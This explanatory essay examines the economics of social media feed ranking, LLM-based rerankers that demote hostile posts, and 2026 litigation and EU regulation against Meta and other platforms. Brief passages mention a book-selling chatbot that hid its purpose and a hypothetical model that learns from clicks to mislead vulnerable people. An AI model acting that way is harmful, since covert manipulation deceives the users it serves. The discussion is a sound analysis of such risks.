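Mass-produced AI videos usually do much less harm to any one person, and they earn money differently. Many platforms pay creators a share of advertising revenue or a bonus that depends on views. If a creator earns $1 per thousand views, a video that takes $200 worth of work needs 200,000 views to break even. For the same $200, the creator could generate 200 videos at $1 each and break even if they averaged 1,000 views. Paying by the view therefore rewards volume once production becomes cheap, even if the platform has no preference for AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, the study that compared AI slop to fast food, makes the same criticism of creator payments.

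The platform's own gain is less obvious. If someone watches ten minutes of generated cat videos instead of filmed ones, the platform sells about the same number of ads and pays creators about the same amount, but the person who filmed the cats loses income. The platform earns more only if the AI videos lengthen people's visits or attract new users, and it earns less if they drive people away. The proportion of AI videos in a feed is therefore not enough to determine whether the platform profits from them.

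There is little sign so far that poor content drives away enough people to matter financially. Horwitz told the BBC that it had never hurt Meta's advertising figures, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*. Horwitz also cited an internal memo's finding that users distrusted the company but kept logging in. Meta's revenue might have grown even faster with better posts, but a company is unlikely to spend much on preventing a loss that it cannot see in its accounts.

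### When harm drives customers away

Advertisers can leave a platform even when its users stay. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers expressed concern about appearing beside offensive posts. The average price of a thousand ad showings there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Other things affect the price, including how many ads a platform shows, but the recovery suggests that advertisers' discomfort does not last. Advertisers may also not know what their ads appear beside. The same researchers cite a study in which advertisers were unaware that their ads were running near misinformation.

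Meta gave priority to fraud that threatened its income. Documents from 2022 describe scam ads as a "low severity" problem, but Meta ordered staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams upset public figures and advertisers and could reduce engagement and revenue. Ordinary users had less influence. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

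Generative AI probably adds least to platforms' revenue from hostile posts, since people already write plenty of them. It adds more to revenue from fraud. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that advertisers were using AI to forge documents in case the company tried to verify their identities, so the tools may weaken identity checks as well as improve the ads. Scams in which AI-generated celebrities recommend investments threaten the brands and public figures Meta has most reason to protect. When a scam uses an invented adviser instead, the victim may be the only one with a reason to complain.

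## Can feeds serve other values without losing revenue?

If hostile posts bring a platform only modest extra revenue, the platform could afford to show fewer of them, provided it could identify them. A conventional ranker is poorly suited to this because it only predicts reactions, but an LLM can compare a post's text with a written standard, such as whether it shows contempt for the other party's voters. Some researchers therefore see LLMs as a way to repair feeds. They consider earlier remedies, such as chronological feeds, "rather blunt instruments", according to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025).

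### Turning a written value into a score

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of the method in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They started from eight attitudes that political scientists already measured in people with surveys, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They then wrote rules for rating how strongly a post would promote each attitude, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). The eight ratings add up to a score between 8 and 24, and the feed puts the highest-scoring posts at the bottom.

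The score for dislike of the other party depends on two things: partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets a 1, a post with one gets a 2, and a post with both gets a 3. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand and agreed closely. They then put the same rules into prompts for GPT-4, one attitude at a time. On 200 posts not used to refine the prompts, GPT-4's total score differed from the human score by 1.2 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.75. An engineer would only have to write different rules to rank posts by a different value.

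Small flaws in the rules can change what the score measures. Under "support for undemocratic practices", a post gets a 3 if it supports such a practice and contains name-calling and exaggeration. It gets a 2 for name-calling or exaggeration alone. A polite proposal to ignore an election result therefore fits none of the ratings, while a rude complaint about taxes could get a 2. The human raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1 for this attitude, but GPT-4 matched them on only 72.5%, perhaps because it followed the rule about tone more literally.

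Jia and colleagues tested the scores on a mock site with 1,380 Democrats and Republicans. A control group of 202 saw no feed, and everyone else viewed 60 political posts. People who saw the worst-rated posts last were about 5 points less hostile to the other party, on a 100-point scale, than people whose posts were ranked by engagement. That test used human ratings, and GPT-4's ratings worked about as well in a later test with 558 people. But a chronological feed reduced hostility just as much in the first test, so the result does not show that a feed needs an LLM to reduce hostility. The time people spent did not measurably differ between feeds, but the researchers had asked them to read all 60 posts, so this is weak evidence about a real platform.

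### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used the same eight attitudes to rerank people's own feeds. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In summer 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed, had an LLM score the political posts, and reordered the feed in about three seconds. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, and about a tenth of what participants normally saw met that threshold.

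After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and inserting extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. People in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their controls and were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more hostile posts were 2.5 degrees colder. While people were scrolling, anger and sadness were 4 to 5 points out of 100 lower in the first group and higher in the second, but the researchers detected no emotional difference in the survey afterwards.

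The two-degree change in the experiment is about as large as the cooling in Americans' feelings towards the other party over three years. The researchers measured it the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted. Still, chronological feeds had not measurably changed affective polarisation in much longer experiments.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the extension deleted no posts because of possible "censorship concerns". Moving a post down can be enough to affect what people choose. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people the same Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. Few participants thought that position had influenced them. Likewise, 74% of the participants on X noticed no effect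 on their experience.

The evidence on engagement is less settled. In the first version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported no statistically significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down. People with the changed feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These drops of 16% and 38% would matter to a platform if they were real, and the study was too small to rule them out. According to The Decoder, the final version found a slight reduction in engagement. The researchers also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, which suggests that a platform could replace them with milder political posts without losing much engagement. In the earlier toy model, the penalty for harm would then cost the platform little money.

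### Five rankers on three platforms

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether such effects last or whether other ways of ranking would work better. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people in the United States. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers chose three of the algorithms through a competition and added two of their own, then randomly assigned each person to one algorithm or to a control group with ordinary feeds.

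Most of the rankers promote bridging content, posts that people on opposing sides both find valuable, but they identify it in different ways. Two use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the experiment, to detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another, Diverse Approval, uses GPT-4o-mini to estimate how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post, from 1 to 5. It keeps the lower score so that one side's enthusiasm can't make up for the other side's dislike. A post that scores 5 and 2 fails with a 2, while one that scores 3 and 4 passes with a 3. A value model that added the two scores would treat these posts alike.

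The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
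| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones rated valuable to both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

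Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from roughly 40, although this change alone is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the improvement in the overall measure came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. General trust in other people rose slightly, which suggests that participants had not simply become more negative about everyone.

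An effect this small could still be a fluke. The study had ten primary outcomes, and a result as strong as the one for polarisation would appear by chance about once in 40 tests. The results for all five rankers point in the same direction, but the rankers share a control group, so a chance change in that group would have shifted all five results together. The agreement with Piccardi and colleagues is more reassuring because they used different participants.

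The measure of experience includes whether people had learned something useful on a platform or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Experience got slightly worse overall (−0.038), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar sources into people's feeds, and bad news or surprises can be unpleasant. Wellbeing, support for political violence and empathy for the other side did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose ranker added news stories.

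The ranker that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones made the best compromise, because it reduced polarisation without measurably worsening people's experience. Diverse Approval, which follows the definition of bridging most literally, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. These results may reflect how the researchers built the ranker more than the idea behind it, since they did not systematically check GPT-4o-mini's estimates against the views of real Republicans and Democrats.

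### Minutes and money

Stray and colleagues report that, across all the rankers, daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X. Relative to average use, those changes are about −7%, −11% and +11%. The figures nearly match the supplement's figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone, so they may leave out the other three. A plain average of all five rankers gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

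The increase on X suggests that X's own ranker was not maximizing the time people spent there. If so, a company can sometimes improve a feed and also increase the time people spend on it. The increase seems to have come from people who already used X regularly, as it disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had spent more than five minutes a week there. On Facebook, which has a much larger advertising business, people spent less time under four of the five rankers.

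Active time is only a rough guide to revenue. If a feed shows one ad for every five posts, a person who views 10 posts a minute for 10 minutes sees 20 ads. If more thoughtful posts keep that person there 5% longer but slow the scrolling to 9 posts a minute, the person sees about 19 ads. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, the percentage drop in ads seen on Facebook was about three times the percentage drop in time spent there. The price of each ad may also change if people's mood affects how often they click or buy. The rankers left ads where they were, but the paper does not report how the changes affected advertising revenue. Active time also doesn't reflect the cost of having an LLM score posts for billions of users.

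Stray and colleagues conclude that "economic tradeoffs do not preclude healthier algorithms". That is reasonable if it means that a platform could survive adopting them. It doesn't show that a company would choose to, because losing several per cent of Facebook's advertising revenue would cost Meta billions of dollars a year, and Meta has set much tighter limits on what its staff could spend to fight scams.

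### Would it work better on everyone?

The researchers expect larger benefits if a platform applied such a ranker to all its users. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on phones, so participants still saw ordinary feeds much of the time. Participants' friends did not change what they posted, and politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers. Some politicians and publishers did change their posts when Facebook changed its formula in 2018.

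These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but creators might also learn to satisfy the classifier without being any more constructive. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. If a platform had used it for everyone, people seeking an audience would have had a reason to pad their posts. A stronger change to the feed could also make people's experience worse, or lead them to switch to a rival that has not changed its feed.

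The sample and the length of the study also limit the conclusions. The researchers showed their screening survey to more than 250,000 people. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People dropped out at similar rates with every ranker, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may differ from ordinary users. Three of the rankers started only in October, about three months before the final survey. The researchers think that is long enough for people to adjust to a new feed, but it is too short to tell whether the benefit would keep growing or fade over several years.

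### What people can change for themselves

Users who do not want to wait for a company to choose better values have some options, though most of the existing tools only remove unwanted material, as *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) notes. LLMs allow more specific requests. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system that Meta has tested on live traffic. People can type, speak or tap a request, such as "less clickbait" or "more posts from close friends". An LLM adds it to a written profile of the person's wishes, and the system scores candidate posts against the profile:

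final score = α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The setting α determines how much a request counts. Suppose someone asks for more hiking. A hiking video has a match of 0.8 and predicted engagement of 0.3, while a post about a celebrity quarrel has a match of 0 and predicted engagement of 0.7 (invented figures). The quarrel post scores higher if α is 0.2 (0.56 to 0.40), but the hiking video scores higher if α is 0.5 (0.55 to 0.35). Requests to see less of something can have a stronger effect, because the system removes any post whose match falls below a threshold, whatever its predicted engagement.

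Meta reports that the system made feeds more relevant and improved users' sentiment. The system may also make money, because people can give their instructions through Meta's AI assistant, and Meta already uses conversations with its AI features to personalise ads.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people see a log of their past requests, change them, and adjust the strength of each one. Someone who habitually clicks on celebrity quarrels but would rather not see them could then make that request outweigh their clicks.

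Third parties can offer feeds too, if the platform lets them. Bluesky gives them the access they need, and services such as Skyfeed and Graze let people build and share feeds based on topics, keywords, emotional signals or authors. On X, Piccardi and colleagues needed no permission for their extension, and they have released the code for others to adapt, according to the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025). But such an extension works in a desktop browser, not in the phone apps.

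### Who decides which values count

Jia and colleagues point out that a feed that ranks by engagement already favours some values over others. Writing down the values a feed should favour makes them easier to debate. In the ranker that did best overall in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, moral outrage lowers a post's score. That would demote cruel pile-ons, but also angry posts about real injustices. The researchers say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a classifier still has to decide which conflict counts as constructive. An LLM may also misjudge the language of a particular community, and its errors would then affect whose posts people see.

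People seem to object mostly to interventions they can see. When Jia and colleagues blurred posts behind content warnings, participants felt that the site threatened free speech. They did not feel this when the site moved the posts down or replaced them, perhaps because nothing on the screen showed the change. A company could therefore avoid complaints by hiding its choices, which would also make them harder to challenge.

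Letting users choose avoids some of this. Platforms could offer sliders for different values, but *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) warns that the sliders reflect their designers' idea of a good feed. Written requests let people describe what they want more freely. But following people's wishes can mean showing them less from the opposing side. That was largely why the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from the tweets people most wanted to see were less angry and partisan than Twitter's own ranked feed.

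## Can courts and regulators change the incentives?

A company might improve its feed despite losing revenue if keeping the old feed would cost it more in fines and damages. Courts and regulators can impose those costs or order a change directly. For most of social media's history, American courts did neither because of a law that Congress passed in the days of message boards.

In 1995, a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy deleted other posts and so behaved like a publisher. A service that deleted nothing would have been safer. Congress removed this perverse incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A person defamed on Facebook can sue whoever wrote the post,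 but not Facebook.

Courts later extended the protection to the way services arrange posts. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by victims of Hamas attacks, who argued that Facebook's algorithms had promoted the group's content. The court reasoned that deciding what to show, and to whom, is part of publishing.

Plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the product's design instead of users' posts. In an early success in 2021, an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents blamed Snap's decision to build the filter, so their case did not depend on anything users had posted. Lawyers have since applied the same reasoning to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and feed ranking.

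### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries accepted versions of this argument within two days. On 24 March, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. Jurors concluded that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

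The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

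The verdicts are based on different wrongs. A company can respond to a finding of deception by being more honest about its product, without changing the product. A finding of negligent design puts more pressure on the company to change the feed itself, but the plaintiff has to show that the design harmed her in particular. The small average effects in mental-health research neither prove nor rule out such individual harm.

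### What the New Mexico judge would not order

In the second phase of New Mexico's case, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category usually applied to things like pollution. He compared the platforms' harm to children to a factory's pollution, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage, on top of the jury's $375 million. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, required warnings, restricted Meta's AI chatbots and told Meta to hide "like" counts on minors' accounts by default. Meta said it would appeal.

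The judge did not order changes to the ranking algorithm, calling the state's proposals for it "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his explanation that changing features used across the industry could put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors. An order might also have conflicted with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press, because those features directly affect how content appears.

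The worry about competitors has some support. When researchers hid toxic posts on three platforms, people spent less time there and used some of the time saved to visit other sites. The demand for something measurable is reasonable but harder to satisfy. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence against each feature will be weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features cause harm in combination. A court that requires separate proof for each feature may therefore never get it.

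### An $18 billion settlement

A federal trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. On August 26, Meta settled with most of the other states, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The court entered the main judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

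The settlement limits children to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. It also blocks access from midnight to 6 a.m. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accepted comparable terms, the daily limit would tighten to 60 minutes on each platform and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). This provision partly answers the New Mexico judge's concern about singling out one company, though the rivals have little reason to accept such terms voluntarily.

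WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block. Young users can also choose a non-personalised feed, and an independent auditor will be involved. The non-personalised feed comes closest to affecting feed ranking, but it leaves the value model unchanged for everyone who does not choose it.

A two-hour daily limit changes Meta's incentives only for teenagers who would otherwise come close to it or exceed it. Suppose that, without the limit, one teenager would spend 50 minutes a day on Instagram and another would spend three hours. Meta can still earn more by keeping the first there for an hour. A more absorbing feed earns nothing extra from the second after two hours, unless a parent has lifted the limit. To earn more from that teenager, Meta would have to earn more per minute, perhaps by showing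 more ads.

Florida refused to join the settlement. Its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm and promised to go to trial, according to Orlando Weekly. If Meta applies the limits only where it has settled, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring Georgia. That would come closer to testing Haidt's claim that the harm is collective than any study of individuals who quit social media.

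### Is a feed's design a form of speech?

Critics of these cases argue that authorities who could not sue platforms over speech have relabelled their target as a product's "design" (Reason, *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict*, 2026). Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) makes this argument in detail and asks the Supreme Court to review a decision that lets Nevada sue over endless scrolling, autoplay, disappearing posts, visible likes and notifications.

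Meta compares each feature with something publishers have always done: endless scrolling with a newspaper adding a section, disappearing posts with a film's limited run in cinemas, and notifications with an advertisement for a forthcoming book. Publishing other people's posts requires deciding how many to show, for how long and to whom, so Meta argues that a state that punishes those decisions is punishing publishing. Meta also points out that Congress extended Section 230 to providers of software that can "filter", "choose" and "organize" content, and argues that it would be odd to let people sue those providers for organising it.

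The Nevada Supreme Court held that the state's claims fall outside Section 230 because they concern "content-neutral" features, not what any video contains. It also held that the First Amendment does not protect those features. Meta argues that both holdings are wrong and that they contradict each other, because the court treated the features as Meta's own choices under Section 230 but did not protect them as Meta's choices under the First Amendment.

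That argument has some force, but a company's own choices are not always speech. Snap came up with its speed filter, but few people would say the filter expressed an opinion. A rule against waking children with notifications would apply regardless of the notifications' content. Meta would reply that people keep scrolling because of the posts, and that a feed without them would not be addictive.

Feed ranking is harder to regulate than notifications because the weights affect which opinions people see. A state that could order X to give replies less weight might reduce quarrels, but it could also use that power to favour its own supporters. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The majority expressly left open whether this protection covers a feed whose algorithm responds only to users'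 behaviour. X's statement that it has removed nearly all hand-written rules from its ranker could therefore weaken a claim that the feed expresses X's views, although people at X still choose the weights.

A company that convinces a court that its ranking is speech risks losing protection under Section 230, which covers only other people's information. In 2024, a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok had recommended a video of a choking "challenge". Citing *Moody*, the court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the suit. Meta argues that the protections of the First Amendment and Section 230 overlap. It counts eight courts that agree with it on Section 230 and four, including Nevada's, that disagree.

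The disagreement affects more than 3,000 suits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. On 10 August, a federal appeals court rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and let the suits go ahead (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). A Supreme Court ruling for Meta could end most of them.

### When the platform writes the ad

Section 230 was easier to apply when platforms wrote almost nothing themselves. It protects a service only from liability for what "another" provider supplies, and it defines a provider to include anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A false promise typed by an advertiser is the advertiser's even if Meta shows it, but Meta looks at least partly responsible if its own software adds the promise, as it did when a reporter placed a test ad for a scam. Grok's altered photographs are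 a similar case, because the company's model makes the picture, although a user requests it.

The rulings so far have let lawsuits proceed without deciding whether the companies are liable. In June 2024, a federal judge in California let the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest pursue Meta over scam cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness. Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising tools had helped shape the ads' content, and the judge held that Meta could not use Section 230 to have the case dismissed while the facts were in dispute. The same month, an appeals court allowed other users to sue Meta for breaking its promise to fight scam ads. In May 2025, a Florida judge let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

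A company can still win a case without the shield. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI warns users about errors and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it.

Meta's new terms make advertisers responsible for whatever its AI adds to their ads, which may let Meta recover its losses from advertisers. But customers cheated through an ad have not agreed to those terms and can still sue Meta. If courts hold platforms liable for generated text but not for selecting other people's posts, using generative models to create content will carry more legal risk than using them to select posts. A company could respond by checking its ads against product catalogues or by requiring a user or advertiser to give final approval.

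### Europe's rules on risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates platforms without requiring a plaintiff to prove an injury. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, public health, children and mental wellbeing, and then take reasonable measures to reduce them. The act lists changing the recommender system as one possible measure. Independent auditors check the results.

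Platforms must also explain the main factors that determine what people see, and offer at least one feed that does not use profiling. In October 2025, a Dutch court ruled that Meta had undermined this choice by returning people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. This data could matter more than published code, since an audit of X's repository found that the most important parts were missing. With records of which posts users were shown, researchers could test whether a new ranker shows children more harmful posts than the old one.

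Enforcement has moved more slowly than the technology:

| Company | What the European Commission has done |
|---|---|
| X | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data |
| X and Grok | Opened a case in January 2026 on whether X had assessed Grok's risks, and extended an older case to X's new Grok-based recommender |
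| TikTok | Made a preliminary finding in February 2026 that its design is addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| Meta | Made preliminary findings in October 2025 on data access and the reporting of illegal content, and a later one on scam ads |

A preliminary finding is not final, and the company can still reply or offer binding commitments. The fine on X was for transparency failures, not for how it ranks posts. In the TikTok case, the Commission went further than the New Mexico judge was willing to go, suggesting that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

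### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems, but only those that meet every part of a long test. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

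The book-selling chatbot that hid its purpose would probably meet every part of the test except significant harm. It changed what many people chose, but the sponsored books were no worse than the others. An AI-written investment scam could easily cause significant harm, though the fraudster might be the one who broke the law. A model that has learned from clicks to mislead a few vulnerable people would be the hardest case. The act covers distortion even when it is an effect rather than a goal, but a company could argue that a technique nobody chose is not "purposefully" manipulative. The act's preamble also excludes common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws.

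The ban therefore covers extreme cases but not small influences on large numbers of people. An ad that gets two extra clicks per thousand showings by exaggerating slightly falls far below the threshold, even if a billion people see it.

### Age limits and restricted feeds

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media services to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The Australian government says platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether children are better off. One child can have several accounts or open a new one with a false age, and anyone can still watch YouTube without logging in.

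Some American states regulate the feed instead. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor a personalised feed that the laws define as addictive. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law in advance but blocked a rule on hiding likes. Florida bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15.

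The feed laws target feed ranking more directly than age limits do, but the evidence for them is thin because the experiments comparing ranked and chronological feeds studied adults. A chronological feed might reduce the time teenagers spend on a platform without improving their mood. Researchers could test this if states introduced the laws at different times and platforms had to share their data.

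### When a penalty would change the ranking

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, as Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, notes, or about $550 million a day. The largest penalties look different beside it:

| Penalty | Amount | Time Meta takes to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's share of the Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
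| Maximum Australian penalty | A$49.5 million | About an hour and a half |
| New Mexico, both phases | $942 million | Less than 2 days |
| Maximum DSA fine, 6% of yearly turnover | $12.1 billion | 22 days |
| Maximum AI Act fine for banned systems, 7% | $14.1 billion | 26 days |
| Settlement with 47 states | Up to $17.1 billion | 31 days |

Meta will pay its settlement with states over ten years, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so the yearly cost is at most about three days' revenue. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that investors seemed unconcerned by the New Mexico judgments, which came to less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion.

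Size alone does not determine whether a penalty works. A payment for past conduct is owed whatever the company does next. A company that cares only about money would change its ranking if:

reduction in the chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > revenue lost by changing

Suppose a less harmful ranking would cost Meta 1% of its revenue, or $2 billion a year, and a DSA case takes three years. Meta would gain $6 billion by keeping the old ranking until the case ends. Even the maximum fine of $12.1 billion would deter it only if changing the ranking lowered the chance of that fine by about 50 percentage points or more. If the change cost 0.1% of revenue, a reduction of five percentage points would be enough. Fines can therefore bring about changes that cost Meta little, such as demoting hostile posts that earn little, more easily than expensive ones. The fines Meta expected over scam ads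 were far smaller than its revenue from the riskiest ads.

Penalties that grow with the harm are harder to treat as a fixed cost. If each of 3,000 plaintiffs won what the Los Angeles jury awarded against Meta, the company would owe $12.6 billion, and each additional child it harmed could add to the total. Few people expect every plaintiff to win, since many will fail to prove that a platform caused their illness. Before the settlement, Meta told the federal court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that sum unlikely, if not impossible, but avoiding even a 1% chance of it would be worth $14 billion.

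The DSA also has a less well-known penalty that avoids the problem of delay. If a company ignores a final decision, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For Meta, the maximum would be about $27 million a day. A ranking change that cost 1% of revenue would lose it $5.5 million a day, so once there is a final decision, complying would be cheaper from the first day.

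In a case brought by Tennessee, the Meta executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's bottom line, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. But Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the Oakland jury that Meta makes no money from people who "step away from the product", according to Ortutay. An auditor with access to Meta's experiments could check both claims by comparing what the company earned from teenagers before and after the two-hour limit.
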